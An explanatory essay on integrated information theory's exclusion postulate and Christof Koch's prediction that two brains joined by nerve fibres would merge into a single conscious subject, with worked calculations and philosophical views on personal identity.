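# Would two joined brains become one mind? The merger prediction of integrated information theory

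## Integrated information theory and its exclusion rule

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004 and has since revised several times with colleagues. Its central claim is that an experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects within a physical system, provided that the system holds together as a whole more strongly than any other system that shares parts with it. Integrated information, written Φ (phi), measures how strongly a system holds together in this way. Tononi and his colleagues use the theory to explain why consciousness depends on the cerebral cortex and hardly at all on the cerebellum, which has more neurons, and why it fades in dreamless sleep while the brain stays active. They also apply it where nobody can ask for a report, as with newborn babies, animals and machines.

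A more exotic case is a pair of human brains joined by nerve fibres. Christof Koch, a neuroscientist and co-author of Tononi's, expects that with enough fibres one new subject would replace the two people. A subject is whoever or whatever is having an experience at a given moment. Koch bases his prediction on IIT's exclusion postulate, under which two conscious systems can never overlap. Judging the prediction therefore requires knowing which quantities the postulate compares.

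### From features of experience to requirements on matter

Tononi starts from experience, whereas much of neuroscience starts from the brain activity that accompanies it. He lists features that he takes every conceivable experience to have, called axioms, and then proposes postulates about what a physical system would have to be like to account for them. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) sets out both lists for the third version of the theory. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022), a preprint whose revised version is dated January 2023, reworks them for the fourth. The newer list of axioms starts with the existence of experience and then gives five properties of it.

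| Property | Axiom: what every experience is like | Postulate: what its physical basis must have |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is something rather than nothing | Units that make a difference and to which something makes a difference |
| Intrinsicality | It exists for itself | Causes and effects within the system |
| Information | It is the particular way it is | One specific cause state and one specific effect state |
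| Integration | It is a whole, not several experiences side by side | Causes and effects that belong to the whole and that separate parts could not supply |
| Exclusion | It is definite: this whole, no more and no less | One definite set of units |
| Composition | It has parts and relations between them | Subsets of units with causes and effects of their own, which can overlap |

Two of these, integration and exclusion, matter most for joined brains. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, illustrate integration with the word HONEYMOON in the middle of a blank page. Seeing it is different from having one experience of HONEY on the left plus another of MOON on the right. For exclusion, they describe someone looking at a bedroom with a blue book in it. That person does not also have a second experience of the same room without colour, or one that includes their blood pressure. The experience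 proceeds in steps of about a hundred milliseconds, and not simultaneously in steps of a few milliseconds or an hour.

The postulates do not follow logically from the axioms. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* points out, Tononi presents the step as an inference to the best explanation. A philosopher who thinks that conscious states have causes but no effects could accept that experience exists and still deny that its basis must make a difference to anything. Tononi and Koch concede that nobody has proved the translation unique, and Albantakis and colleagues still list its soundness as a point on which the theory may be wrong. The step is a large one for exclusion, because the axiom is only that an experience has borders for whoever has it, while the postulate is that two conscious sets of neurons cannot share a neuron. *The Problem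 with Phi*, a critique from 2015, objects to stretching the axiom beyond what experience itself reveals.

### Cause-effect power, the weakest cut and the complex

A system has cause-effect power to the degree that its present state constrains its own past and future states. In principle, an investigator can measure this by putting the system's units into each of their possible states in turn, holding everything outside the system fixed, and recording which states follow and how often. Observing the system without intervening would not be enough, since it might never enter most of its possible states.

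Tononi and Koch give an example with three logic gates, A, B and C, each either ON or OFF. C is an XOR gate, which turns ON when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, was ON a step earlier. If C is OFF now, A and B must have been both ON or both OFF, which rules out two of their four possible past states. C also feeds into B, an AND gate, which turns ON only if all its inputs are ON, so B will be OFF at the next step. These constraints on the past and future are the cause-effect power of C in its present state.

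*System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) derives IIT 4.0's numerical measure for a system as a whole and tests it on small networks. The measure starts from how much more probable the system's present state makes a particular next state than chance would. Four ON/OFF units that completely determine one another pick out one next state among sixteen and score 4 bits. If one of the four becomes unreliable and goes into the expected state only six times in ten, the score falls to just under 2. The drop is steep because the formula multiplies the gain in probability by the probability itself, which penalises a system for spreading its influence over several outcomes. Adding units can therefore raise or lower the score. A larger system can constrain more, but it also has more states over which its influence can spread, so a pair of brains does not outscore a single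 brain merely by being bigger.

Integrated information is the part of this power that a cut destroys. Cutting, here, means replacing the influence of some units on others with random noise. For effects, the loss from a given cut is

φ_e = p × log₂(p ÷ p_cut)

where p is the probability that the intact system moves into the next state that its present state most strongly selects, and p_cut is the probability of the same move after the cut. A matching formula covers causes, and the smaller of the two results counts. Take two units, each of which copies the other's last state, and let both be OFF. Undisturbed, they stay OFF for ever, so p is 1. Now replace the wire from A to B with tosses of a coin. B ends up OFF only half the time, p_cut is ½, and the loss is 1 bit. If the wire from B to A had been missing from the start, a cut in that direction would have cost nothing, and the pair would have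 had no integrated information at all.

That last result holds generally, because a system's Φ depends only on what is lost at its minimum partition, the cut that makes the least difference. Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011) note in *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats* that a large network plus one unconnected unit always has a Φ of zero, since cutting between them changes nothing. A network in which signals run only forwards also has a Φ of zero. So does the sensor of a digital camera, an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because its many photodiodes record a picture between them but none affects another.

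Comparing raw losses would bias the search for the weakest point toward cuts around single units, which sever few connections and so tend to cause small losses whatever the shape of the network. Marshall and colleagues correct for this by dividing each loss by the largest loss that the cut could have caused, which equals the number of connections that could run across it. In a system of six units, nine connections could run in one direction between two groups of three, but only five could run into a single unit from the rest. If only one connection actually runs from one group to the other, the loss there is small relative to the maximum of nine, and the search picks the gap between the groups. Albantakis and colleagues mention this layout, two large sets of units joined by a narrow bridge, as one that the corrected method handles properly. The system's score is the undivided loss at the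 weakest point.

A complex is a set of units whose score exceeds that of every set that overlaps it, and according to IIT only a complex is conscious. Albantakis and colleagues compute an example with three units. A alone scores 0.06, all three together score 0.13, and the pair AB scores 0.17, so AB is the complex. The trio is integrated to some degree, but it is not conscious because it overlaps AB, which scores higher. The procedure then sets A and B aside and repeats the search among the remaining units until it has divided the whole system into complexes that do not overlap. Six units in three tightly linked pairs, with weak links between the pairs, form three complexes. In another of their networks, a group of four units scores slightly higher than the full six. An outside observer would see six units acting as one, but according to IIT only four of them would make up the principal subject.

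All these networks are tiny because a full analysis has to consider every candidate set, every way to cut it and every scale at which to describe it. The number of cases grows so fast with network size that Albantakis and colleagues call a full analysis feasible only for idealised systems of a few units. Nobody has calculated Φ for one human brain, let alone for two joined brains. Predictions about brains are therefore extrapolations from small networks and from what anatomists know about wiring.

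### The wording of the exclusion postulate

Oizumi and colleagues state the rule most directly: "Of all overlapping sets of elements, only one set can be conscious". That set is the one whose cause-effect structure is hardest to reduce to that of its parts. A year later, Tononi and Koch wrote that the structure must be definite, meaning that it belongs to a single set of elements, "neither less nor more", the one with maximal Φ. Otherwise, they argue, the difference that each element makes would be counted several times. IIT 4.0 requires the conscious system to have its cause-effect state "as *this* set of units", and it selects the set by the general principle that what exists is what exists the most. This wording is more abstract, but the consequence for overlapping systems is the same.

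The quantity that the postulate compares has changed, however. In the 2014 and 2015 papers, a single number, Φ, was used both to pick out the complex and to give the amount of its consciousness. It measured how much a system's whole cause-effect structure changed under the minimum partition. Albantakis and colleagues use two quantities instead. They pick out the complex using φ_s, the "system integrated information" in the formula above. They then work out the complex's inner structure and add up the integrated information of all its components. This sum is now called Φ and stands for the amount of consciousness. When Koch or other writers compare the Φ of a whole with the Φ of its parts to decide which of them is conscious, the corresponding quantity in the newer notation is φ_s.

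φ_s and Φ can rank systems differently. A ring of six units, each copying the one before it, has a φ_s of 1.74 and a Φ of 7.65. A network of five units with more varied connections has a lower φ_s, 1.1, but a higher Φ, 10.79. These networks are separate, so neither excludes the other. But nothing in the definitions prevents the same reversal between overlapping systems, in which case the system that would have had the richer experience would not be conscious.

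Overlapping systems can have exactly equal scores, especially in symmetrical networks, so the theory needs a rule for ties. If three identical units, A, B and C, form a triangle and the pairs score highest, then AB, BC and AC score the same and each overlaps the other two. Marshall and colleagues treat tied systems that overlap as excluding each other, so that none of them is a complex, and continue the search without them. Albantakis and colleagues choose "the next best system that is unique" and refer to Marshall and colleagues' paper for the details. Neither paper allows both tied systems to be conscious or picks one at random. For joined brains, this would matter only if the pair and one of the single brains had exactly equal scores. Under Albantakis and colleagues' wording, the conscious subject would then presumably be a slightly different set of neurons, perhaps one brain minus a few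 cells.

Exclusion applies to scale as well as to extent. The same brain can be described in terms of molecules, neurons or whole regions, and in time steps of a millisecond or a second. According to IIT, only the description that yields the maximum integrated information bears on consciousness, and the others are excluded, just as overlapping sets of units with lower values are.

The postulate also makes a system's consciousness depend on what it is part of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the simplest conscious thing as a photodiode, two elements that can distinguish light from dark, but only if it is not part of a system with greater Φ. Inside such a system, it could work exactly as before and have no experience of its own. Koch's prediction for two people has the same form, with a brain in place of the photodiode.

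### Silent neurons and disabled ones

Φ depends on how a system's units could affect one another, not on how many signals pass between them. The two copying units above were both OFF and would have stayed OFF forever, yet the cut between them removed a full bit, because A could have been ON, and B would then have turned ON too. If A had been jammed OFF, the cut would have removed nothing. A would have looked the same, but it could no longer have affected B.

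Albantakis and colleagues show the difference in the five-unit network mentioned earlier. When its unit E is on, the network is a complex with a Φ of 10.79. When E is off but working, all five units still form a complex, and Φ is somewhat higher. When the researchers fix E permanently in the OFF state, the complex shrinks to the other four units and Φ falls to 3.31. Tononi and Koch compare a silent neuron to the dog that did not bark in the Sherlock Holmes story. Its silence is evidence about the past, since some pasts would have made it fire, and it limits what can happen next. They infer that a cortex whose main neurons are nearly all silent could still support experience, perhaps of the contentless kind that some meditators seek, but that it would support none if a drug or a laser prevented those neurons from firing.

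The same is true of connections. Albantakis and colleagues predict that changing the strength of connections inside the conscious part of the brain should change experience even if neural activity stays exactly the same. A bundle of fibres between two brains would then count from the moment it could carry signals. Even if no impulse crossed it for a tenth of a second, the bundle would still contribute to the pair's integrated information, because the neurons at either end could have fired and their silence would constrain what the neurons on the far side do next. If a surgeon blocked the fibres with an anaesthetic, the bundle would drop out of the calculation, although a recording from it would look the same. Neural activity does affect the result, since φ_s is calculated for a system in a particular state, but switching E off in the five-unit network changed φ_s only slightly.

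Heavy signaling between two regions is also not enough to put them in the same complex. Signals pass constantly through the whole brain, and between the brain and the body, yet Albantakis and colleagues think the main complex may lie mostly in the rear part of the cortex, with other regions outside it. This claim is one of the more testable parts of the theory, and it distinguishes the theory from accounts on which a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Measuring how much two joined brains exchange would therefore not settle how many subjects there are, because that depends on how each neuron could affect the others.

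### One subject and one person

The exclusion rule determines from the causal facts how many subjects exist at a moment and which units belong to each. Every complex is a subject, and no unit belongs to more than one. If the pair of brains forms a single complex, it is one subject, and neither brain is a subject by itself. If each brain contains its own complex with a higher score than the pair, there are at least two subjects.

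The axioms and postulates do not directly address which person, if any, has survived. They concern an experience here and now. Albantakis and colleagues leave the sense of self and the feeling of time passing out of the axioms because an experience can lack either. A person is ordinarily someone who lasts through changes of experience and through dreamless sleep, but the complex does not have that kind of permanence. Tononi and Koch say that the set of neurons that forms it may vary from moment to moment, and may grow, shrink or move within one brain, and nobody supposes that a person dies each time this happens. So Koch's claim that the two original subjects would cease to exist follows from IIT in a limited sense, since neither of the earlier complexes would exist at that moment. Whether two people would have died, would both live on in the new subject, or would return unharmed when someone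 cut the fibres depends on what makes a person the same person over time, and IIT has no postulate about that.

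## Two small networks joined by links

Under IIT, a calculation determines whether two linked systems are one subject or two, and one of the earliest such calculations used a network similar in form to a pair of joined brains. Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, simulated two groups of eight elements with links running in both directions between them. He called the groups "hemispheres" and modelled the links on the corpus callosum, the bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the cerebral cortex. A seventeenth element sent signals to all the others and represented the input that both hemispheres receive from deeper parts of the brain.

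With the links in place, the sixteen elements of the hemispheres formed a single complex with a Φ of 72 bits. When Tononi cut the links, it split into two complexes of eight elements, each with a Φ of 61 bits. He offered this as an explanation of why split-brain patients seem to have a separate experience in each hemisphere after surgeons sever the callosum.

The measure behind these figures is older than φ_s. Tononi divided a set of elements into two parts, replaced the outputs of one part with random noise, and measured how varied a response the noise could produce in the other. He repeated this in the opposite direction and added the two results. Φ was the sum at the weakest division, the one where the sum was smallest relative to the most that the two parts could have exchanged. This Φ described what a network could do over all its states, whereas φ_s applies to a network in one state.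 The 72 bits are therefore on a different scale from the values below 1 in later papers.

Linking the hemispheres raised Φ by 11 bits over what either had alone, a modest gain for a doubling in size. A network's wiring can matter more than its size. *An information integration theory of consciousness* also describes a network of eight elements, with connections Tononi had optimised for high Φ, that scored 74 bits, slightly more than the two linked hemispheres.

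### What changed after 2004

Tononi's 2004 rule for picking out complexes differed from the present one. He discarded any set that lay inside a larger set with higher Φ, because it was merely part of a larger whole. Containing a smaller set with higher Φ did not disqualify a larger one, and complexes could overlap. So while the links were in place, neither hemisphere was a complex, and since Tononi identified complexes with the "subjects" of experience, neither was a subject. After the cut, the seventeen-element set was still a complex, with a low Φ, and it overlapped both hemispheres. Tononi wrote that the hemispheres still formed one entity in a sense, although they shared very little information.

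The exclusion postulate removes that third, overlapping subject. The 2004 rule already implied that the parts of a whole with higher Φ are not subjects. Someone who accepted the earlier theory but rejected the later postulate would therefore still have to accept that two people could cease to be separate subjects if they were joined into a whole with higher Φ.

The version of the theory that Oizumi and colleagues published in 2014 also counts influence in each direction separately, whereas Tononi had added the two directions together. Under his method, a purely one-way influence could give a network a positive Φ. In his example, one element sent signals to three others and received none, and the four formed a complex of 10 bits. In the 2014 version, that network scores zero, as does any set that includes his seventeenth element, if that element receives nothing in return. For two networks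 to become one system, signals must be able to travel from each to the other, so a shared input is not enough, however strong it is.

Two networks could belong to the same subject through an intermediary. In a second simulation, Tononi linked a "visual" module and an "auditory" module to a third module, with no direct connection between the first two. All twelve elements formed one complex with a Φ of 61 bits. When he inactivated the four auditory elements, the complex shrank to the remaining eight and its Φ fell only to 57 bits.

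### Links that are too weak

Tononi's 2004 paper also includes a network that does not merge. It has three modules of eight elements each, with strong connections inside each module and little interaction between modules. Each module is a complex with a Φ of 20 bits. Tononi used this network to explain why the cerebellum contributes so little to consciousness.

A figure by Tononi and Koch shows the same outcome for a system that starts out whole. A group of strongly connected simulated cortical areas forms one complex. As noise weakens the areas' influence on one another, the group's Φ drops, and the group eventually breaks down into five small complexes. These five still interact, and the larger system they form is still somewhat integrated, with a Φ of 0.03. But each of the five has a Φ of 0.19, so the larger system is not a complex and has no experience.

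The larger system's Φ has to exceed that of each rival, not the sum of its parts' values, which here would be 0.95. If stronger links raised its Φ to slightly above 0.19, while the five kept their values and no other set had a higher Φ, one subject would replace five. Φ itself can change smoothly as the links strengthen, but the number of subjects jumps when one set overtakes another. *Informational structures*, a 2018 paper that defines a variant of the measure for a class of dynamical systems, considers a group of two nodes and a group of three. It reports no integration while the groups are separate, and integration that depends on the strength of the link once they are joined.

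### The condition for merger

Call the two networks A and B, and call the set of all their units AB. In the notation of IIT 4.0, AB is a single subject if

φ_s(AB) > φ_s(S) for every other set S that shares at least one unit with AB.

A and B are two of these rival sets, so the whole must score higher than each of them, but it must also score higher than every other rival. Sixteen units, as in Tononi's hemispheres, have 65,535 non-empty subsets, and all of them except the full set are rivals to the whole. Only 510 of the subsets lie entirely within one group of eight, and the rest include units from both groups.

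Linking the networks can change φ_s(A) from its value in isolation, as well as changing φ_s(AB), because Albantakis and colleagues hold everything outside a candidate system fixed, and for A that includes the units of B that send signals into it. Similarly, Tononi's 61 bits are the Φ of a hemisphere after the cut. His result implies only that a hemisphere's Φ inside the joined network did not exceed 72 bits.

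The role of the links becomes clear from the way φ_s depends on the weakest cut. One possible cut runs through the links between A and B and leaves everything else intact. Let L be the loss that it causes. If φ_s were simply the smallest loss from any cut, φ_s(AB) could never be greater than L, and merger would require

L > φ_s(A) and L > φ_s(B).

For A and B to merge, cutting the links would have to do more damage to the pair than the weakest cut inside A does to A, or the weakest cut inside B does to B. Weak links fail this test however large the two networks are. Strengthening the connections within A and B can make the test harder to pass, since it can raise the scores that L has to exceed.

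The current definition complicates this argument slightly, because it ranks cuts by their loss relative to the number of connections that could cross them. Between two networks of fifty units each, 2,500 connections could run in one direction, so fifty links would be only 2 per cent of the maximum. If two networks are similar in size and densely connected internally, with sparse links between them, the cut with the lowest relative loss will normally be the one that separates them. φ_s(AB) then equals L, and the simple argument holds.

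But the score is still the undivided loss, so the total effect of the links determines whether the pair outscores its parts. Sparse links can therefore unite two large networks if there are enough links in total and the networks have weak points of their own.

L is also not a strict ceiling on φ_s(AB) under this definition. Suppose A has ten units and B has ninety. At most 900 connections could run from one to the other, whereas 2,500 could cross a cut that divides the hundred units evenly. The even cut could cause a greater loss than cutting the links, but a smaller fraction of the maximum possible for that cut. The even cut would then set the score, and φ_s(AB) would be higher than L. The inequality with L is therefore a good guide for two similar networks with few links, but less reliable when a large network is joined to a small one.

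Noise also makes merger harder, because φ_s falls when a system is less likely to enter the next state it selects. If A and B each enter their part of that state nine times in ten, independently of each other, the pair enters the full state only about eight times in ten. This penalty grows with the number of unreliable units, so it is larger for the pair than for either network alone, and the links between two large, noisy networks have to make up for it.

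### A patch across both networks

If AB does not score highest, the set that does may lie inside one of the networks, or it may combine some units from A with some from B. In the six-unit network where a group of four scored highest, the other two units were left out even though they interacted with the group. The same could happen when two networks are linked. The search for complexes would then continue among the remaining units, and those left in A and those left in B could form complexes of their own. Two linked networks could therefore contain three subjects, one with units in both.

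Hosaka (2025), in *Graph neural networks for integrated information and major complex estimation*, looked for this kind of transition in systems of 100 nodes, each split into two halves of fifty. Any two nodes in the first half had a 60 per cent chance of a connection, and any two in the second had a 40 per cent chance. Hosaka varied the chance of a connection between nodes in different halves from zero to 40 per cent, using fifty randomly generated systems at each setting.

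With no links between the halves, the major complex, meaning the set with the highest Φ, was always the denser half. When the chance of a link reached 1 to 2 per cent, the major complex included nodes from both halves in nearly every system. That is about 25 to 50 links, compared with some 1,200 connections inside the two halves. The complex then contained only about 60 of the 100 nodes on average. It grew gradually as Hosaka added more links, but only up to about 93 nodes, so on these estimates the two networks never merge completely.

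These are estimates by a neural network, however, and nobody can check them against exact values for 100 nodes. Hosaka calculated Φ exactly, using the 2014 version of the theory, for 3,000 random networks of five to seven nodes, and trained the neural network to predict the results from the wiring and a few other features. It correctly identified the whole major complex in 58 per cent of small networks not used in training. For larger, well-connected networks, its Φ values were lower than the trend in the exact results would suggest, and Hosaka presents the findings as qualitative.

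Part of the result also came from the training. To train the program on separate systems, Hosaka added pairs of unconnected networks in which only the nodes with the higher Φ could be in the major complex. As expected, the program then chose the denser half when there were no links. The quick merger at 1 or 2 per cent may partly reflect the program's design. It passes information from node to node along the connections, so a few links are enough for features of one half to influence how it classifies the other. By the argument about cuts, 25 links would unite the halves only if losing them did more damage than the weakest cut within the denser half, and Hosaka did not calculate either loss.

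### Why nobody knows the threshold for brains

An exact answer for two brains would require a table giving the probability of each next state from each present state. Seven ON/OFF units have 128 states, so their table has 16,384 entries. A hundred units have about 10³⁰ states, and an investigator would have to set the system to each one. Hosaka puts the practical limit for exact calculations with the 2014 version of the theory at fewer than ten units, and needed more than thirty minutes on average for one seven-unit network. A shortcut that considers only cuts around single units reduced the time by less than a tenth.

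The calculation would also have to cover every scale of description. A description of a single neuron over a tenth of a second could distinguish two states, firing or silent, or as many as 256, depending on the number of spikes. Links between two brains might produce a merger at the scale of single neurons but leave two separate complexes at the scale of groups of neurons. The result would depend on which scale had the highest integrated information.

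Tononi and Koch accept that nobody can determine Φ precisely for a realistic system, but they argue that the theory still supports predictions. Researchers use the perturbational complexity index as a practical stand-in. They stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how compressible the electrical response is. The index was high in every conscious person tested by 2015 and fell in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. It measures how widespread and varied the cortex's response is, but it does not compare overlapping sets of neurons, so it could not establish where one subject ends and another begins.

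Nobody can convert the condition for merger into a number of fibres. L depends on how strongly each fibre affects the neurons it reaches, where it ends and how reliably those neurons respond, so two bundles with the same number of fibres could have quite different effects. The other side of the inequality, the loss at the weakest point within a single brain, is also unknown. Tononi's simulation doesn't help to estimate the number, since he reports Φ only for the full set of links and for none. If IIT is right that an ordinary brain contains one main complex spanning both hemispheres, the 200 million fibres of the human callosum are enough, but nobody knows how far below that number a join would stop working.

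## Two people joined by an artificial bundle of nerve fibres

Koch calls the joining of two people's brains "brain bridging". He discusses it in the tenth chapter of *The Feeling of Life Itself*, his 2019 book on IIT, along with split brains and what he calls an "über-mind". In *Conscious Matter and Matters of Conscience*, a review essay on the book, Owen (2020) expects some readers to take this part for science fiction. Koch also wrote a short story about brain bridging for *Nature* in 2020, set almost a decade after the technique is introduced, when people undergo it both legally and illegally. *Then I Am Myself the World* (Koch, 2024) does not give the idea its own heading, but Koch has returned to it in interviews and debates, usually describing it in two stages.

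### From a few wires to one wire too many

Koch's most detailed spoken account is in organism.earth's *DMT and Integrated Information Theory* (2025), a transcript of his conversation with the interviewer Hans Busstra. Koch imagines a few wires running from his visual cortex to Busstra's and back. He would begin to see, dimly, what Busstra sees, laid over his own view of the room, and would notice what he looks like from the outside, but he would still be Christof. When Busstra asked whether anyone knows that it would look like this, Koch said no, but that he would expect it because the neurons in a person's visual cortex account for the form of what that person sees.

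According to IIT, Busstra's neurons lie outside Koch's complex in this first stage, below the threshold, just as Koch's own eyes do. Busstra's neurons can still change the state of neurons inside the complex and so change what Koch experiences. Koch's experience would then resemble Busstra's, but the two men could not share a single experience, because two complexes have no units in common. Koch's comparison with virtual-reality goggles fits this well, because goggles also act on a viewer from outside.

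In the second stage, the engineers keep adding wires. At some point one more wire raises the Φ of the two brains together above that of either brain alone. Koch says that Hans and Christof are then both gone, and a new mind sees through four eyes and speaks with two mouths. He described the same sequence in a June 2025 debate with the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor, which Mind Matters' *Neuroscientist Christof Koch proposes a bold brain experiment* transcribes. He called the procedure a reverse commissurotomy, after the operation that cuts the corpus callosum, and supposed 200 million added fibres "for the sake of argument". He expected an "abrupt transition" to a single mind with four hemispheres.

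In the debate and in the conversation with Busstra, Koch says without qualification that the transition happens. In a podcast interview, Into the Impossible's *What Human Quality Keeps Us Ahead Of AI*, he says only that it "may well happen" once there are enough wires. The cautious wording is better supported, since nobody knows whether any number of wires would give two real brains the highest score.

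Koch also applies the idea to two people. His 2015 paper with Tononi describes the reverse process within one head, in which the fibres of the callosum weaken until a small further loss suddenly splits one experience into two. Tononi's 2004 simulation joined two model hemispheres into one complex. Anyone who accepts both results will find Koch's conclusion hard to resist, but both concern the halves of a single brain.

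The split-brain operation is Koch's main reason for expecting a merger. In *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness*, he says that cutting the callosum leaves two conscious minds in one skull, neither with access to the other. If the callosum's roughly 200 million fibres are enough to make one mind out of two halves that could each support one, a similar bundle between two people might do the same. Any doubt about whether split-brain patients have two minds also weakens this argument, and that question depends on evidence from the patients.

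Koch told Egnor that brain bridging would be a way to test his view of the mind, but it is hard to see what the experimenters would look for. In split-brain patients, the main evidence is a failure to pass on information. A patient who holds a key out of sight in the left hand often cannot name it, because the half of the brain that feels the key is cut off from the half that speaks. If the experimenters put a key in Hans's hand and Christof's mouth said "key", that would show that information had crossed the bridge, but it would cross in the first stage too, if some of the wires carried touch. Asking the pair how many they are would be no better, since Koch holds that behaviour cannot settle whether something is conscious. On his theory, the deciding evidence would be a calculation of φ_s for both brains, which is far out of reach.

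### Where the fibres end

Koch mostly discusses the number of wires. The condition for merger also depends on which parts of the two brains the wires connect, because each person already has a corpus callosum joining their own two hemispheres, and a chain of hemispheres can be cut at any of its links.

A calculation with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that a single hemisphere would score 8 and that cutting one person's callosum causes a loss of 10. If the callosum is the brain's weakest point, the whole brain scores 10, which is more than either hemisphere, so it is one subject. Now suppose artificial fibres join two such people, and cutting all the fibres would cause a loss of 14. Assume also that losses from separate bundles add up, and ignore noise. The fibres can all run between the two right hemispheres, or half can join the right hemispheres and half the left ones.

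| Set of hemispheres | All fibres right to right | Half right to right, half left to left |
|---|---|---|
| One hemisphere | 8 | 8 |
| One person's two hemispheres | 10 | 10 |
| The two right hemispheres | **14** | 7 |
| All four hemispheres | 10 | **14** |

In the first arrangement, all four hemispheres together score only 10, because cutting off one person's left hemisphere loses no more integrated information than it did before. The two right hemispheres together have the highest score and become one subject. Each left hemisphere is a separate complex with a score of 8, so the operation has turned two subjects into three. Adding more fibres to the same bundle would not join all four hemispheres into one subject, since the callosa would remain the weak points.

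In the second arrangement, separating the two people means cutting both bundles, for a loss of 14. Separating one hemisphere from the other three means cutting a callosum and a bundle, for a loss of 17. The four hemispheres together therefore score 14, the smaller loss. This is higher than any rival's score, so they form the four-hemisphere subject Koch describes. The first arrangement has the same fibres but a different number of subjects.

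The threshold in the second arrangement is 10, so the artificial fibres together have to matter slightly more than one callosum does. If the callosum were the weakest point of a brain, and artificial fibres were as effective as natural ones, Koch's 200 million fibres would be roughly at the threshold. If a brain has a weaker point elsewhere, fewer would be enough.

The position of the fibres from front to back may matter just as much. In the debate, Egnor answered Koch with the example of Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins whose brains are joined. Koch replied that they are joined at the thalamus, deep in the brain, while their cortical hemispheres remain separate. He added that if the prefrontal parts were joined, they would have "a single intellect". But Koch also thinks that experience depends mainly on the back of the cortex. On the podcast Mindscape he associates the prefrontal cortex with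 planning and intelligence, which he distinguishes from consciousness, though he concedes that the field has not settled where the neural basis of consciousness lies. If he is right about the back of the cortex, a thick bundle between two prefrontal cortices could leave two subjects who plan together very well. A bundle between the rear cortices would be more likely to merge them, though their planning might remain partly separate.

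The merger could also be lopsided, if the set with the highest score were all of Hans's complex plus a patch of Christof's visual cortex. It would then be odd to say that Hans had gone, since the new subject would have almost exactly the neurons he had before the operation. Christof would have lost part of his visual cortex to someone else.

### Two subjects gone and two people gone

When Koch says that Hans and Christof are gone, he could mean that two complexes have ceased to exist or that two people have. Only the first follows from IIT. Rose (2019), reviewing *The Feeling of Life Itself*, takes Koch to be making the stronger prediction that two linked people would lose their separate identities in a new unity.

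Koch's remarks about sleep suggest why the two claims should be kept apart. In Nautilus' *What Counts as Consciousness* (2024), he says that in deep sleep "you do not exist for yourself", although your body and brain still exist for others. He says that volunteers woken from dreamless sleep in the laboratory mostly report that nothing was going through their minds. On this view a subject goes out of existence most nights, but Koch doesn't conclude that a person dies each time.

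Koch uses similar words for his experience with the psychedelic drug 5-MeO-DMT, in which there was "no Christof", no memory and no time, only light, terror and ecstasy. He was still having an experience but had lost the sense of being someone. He nevertheless counts the episode as his own, remembers it and says that it took away his fear of death. In Beshara Magazine's *Christof Koch* (2026), he also uses "disappear" for his eventual death. Since the disappearance of Christof can mean a night's sleep, a drug experience or death, the word alone does not show which of these a merger would resemble.

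An important difference between a merger and dreamless sleep is that after a merger, Christof's neurons would support the experience of a subject that extends into another skull. Someone might reasonably think this makes a merger worse than sleep, or at least less like resting. But the difference concerns what replaces the old subject, and it doesn't settle whether the person can come back.

Owen raises a related problem for Koch's whole approach. Augustine and Descartes are often read as arguing from the fact of thinking to the existence of a thinker, whereas Koch argues only that his experience exists. But he also writes about what experience is like "for me". Owen suggests that if experience always belongs to someone, an account of consciousness still does not explain the subject who has it, and this would also be true after a merger.

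Philosophers discussed the fusion of persons long before Koch. Derek Parfit's paper "Personal Identity" (1971) describes an imaginary world in which fusion is a natural process. Two people's bodies grow into one while they are unconscious, and the person who wakes up seems to remember both lives. Compatible tastes and intentions survive together, while conflicting ones cancel out or weaken, so a Labour voter who fuses with a Conservative becomes a floating voter.

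Parfit thought that some people would regard fusion as death, because the person who wakes up is not wholly like either of the two who fell asleep. He himself thought that what matters in survival is psychological, namely memories, intentions, character and the causal links that carry them forward. These links can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and they can run from two people to one. On this view, someone facing fusion should ask how much of what he cares about would continue. Most of it may, even if there is no good answer to whether the resulting person would be him.

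Parfit's case, like most later ones, starts from the assumption that one mind results. Koch adds a theory of when that would be true. His case also makes survival easier to believe in, because both brains stay intact, with the connections that store each person's memories still in place, whereas Parfit's two people end up with one body and a blended character. Whether the merged subject could recall Christof's childhood as readily as Christof did would depend on how the bridge affected the neurons involved. If surgeons later cut the bridge, the two resulting subjects would probably have most of the memories and habits that Hans and Christof had before, plus whatever each retained from the time in between.

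On Parfit's view, death at the threshold is implausible because Koch's transition is so sharp. One added wire can change which set of neurons has the highest score, but it can hardly change anyone's memories, plans or character. If a person consists of such things, Hans and Christof are almost exactly as they were before the wire was added. The number of subjects has dropped from two to one, but little has happened to either person. To hold that one wire kills two people, Koch would have to identify each person with a particular complex and then explain why losing that complex in sleep is harmless.

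Animalists such as Eric Olson, author of *The Human Animal* (1997), hold that each of us is a human organism. Two living organisms would remain after the bridge was connected, so there would still be two people, although they would have a single mind between them. *Combining Minds* (2019), by Luke Roelofs, defends the possibility of a conscious whole with conscious parts, in which case Hans and Christof could continue as subjects inside the über-mind. Roelofs's position conflicts directly with IIT, because the exclusion postulate forbids such overlap. Olson's conflicts only with the inference from the number of subjects to the number of people.

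The distinction would matter to anyone offered the operation. If only the first claim is true, being joined by a bridge that surgeons can switch off is more like being anaesthetised, with an unusual experience in the middle. If the second is also true, switching the bridge on kills two people, and switching it off creates two new people with the originals' memories. IIT gives the same Φ values in both cases.

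### Neurons without partners

William Benzon, who writes on cognition and culture, rejects the proposal on physical grounds in *Direct Brain-to-Brain Thought Transfer*, which discusses ideas from Koch and from Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants. The callosum joins two hemispheres that developed together. Two strangers' brains did not, and no neuron in one has a matching partner in the other to which an engineer could connect it. A receiving neuron also cannot distinguish an impulse from its own brain from one that came from the other brain. Benzon therefore expects confusion rather than communication.

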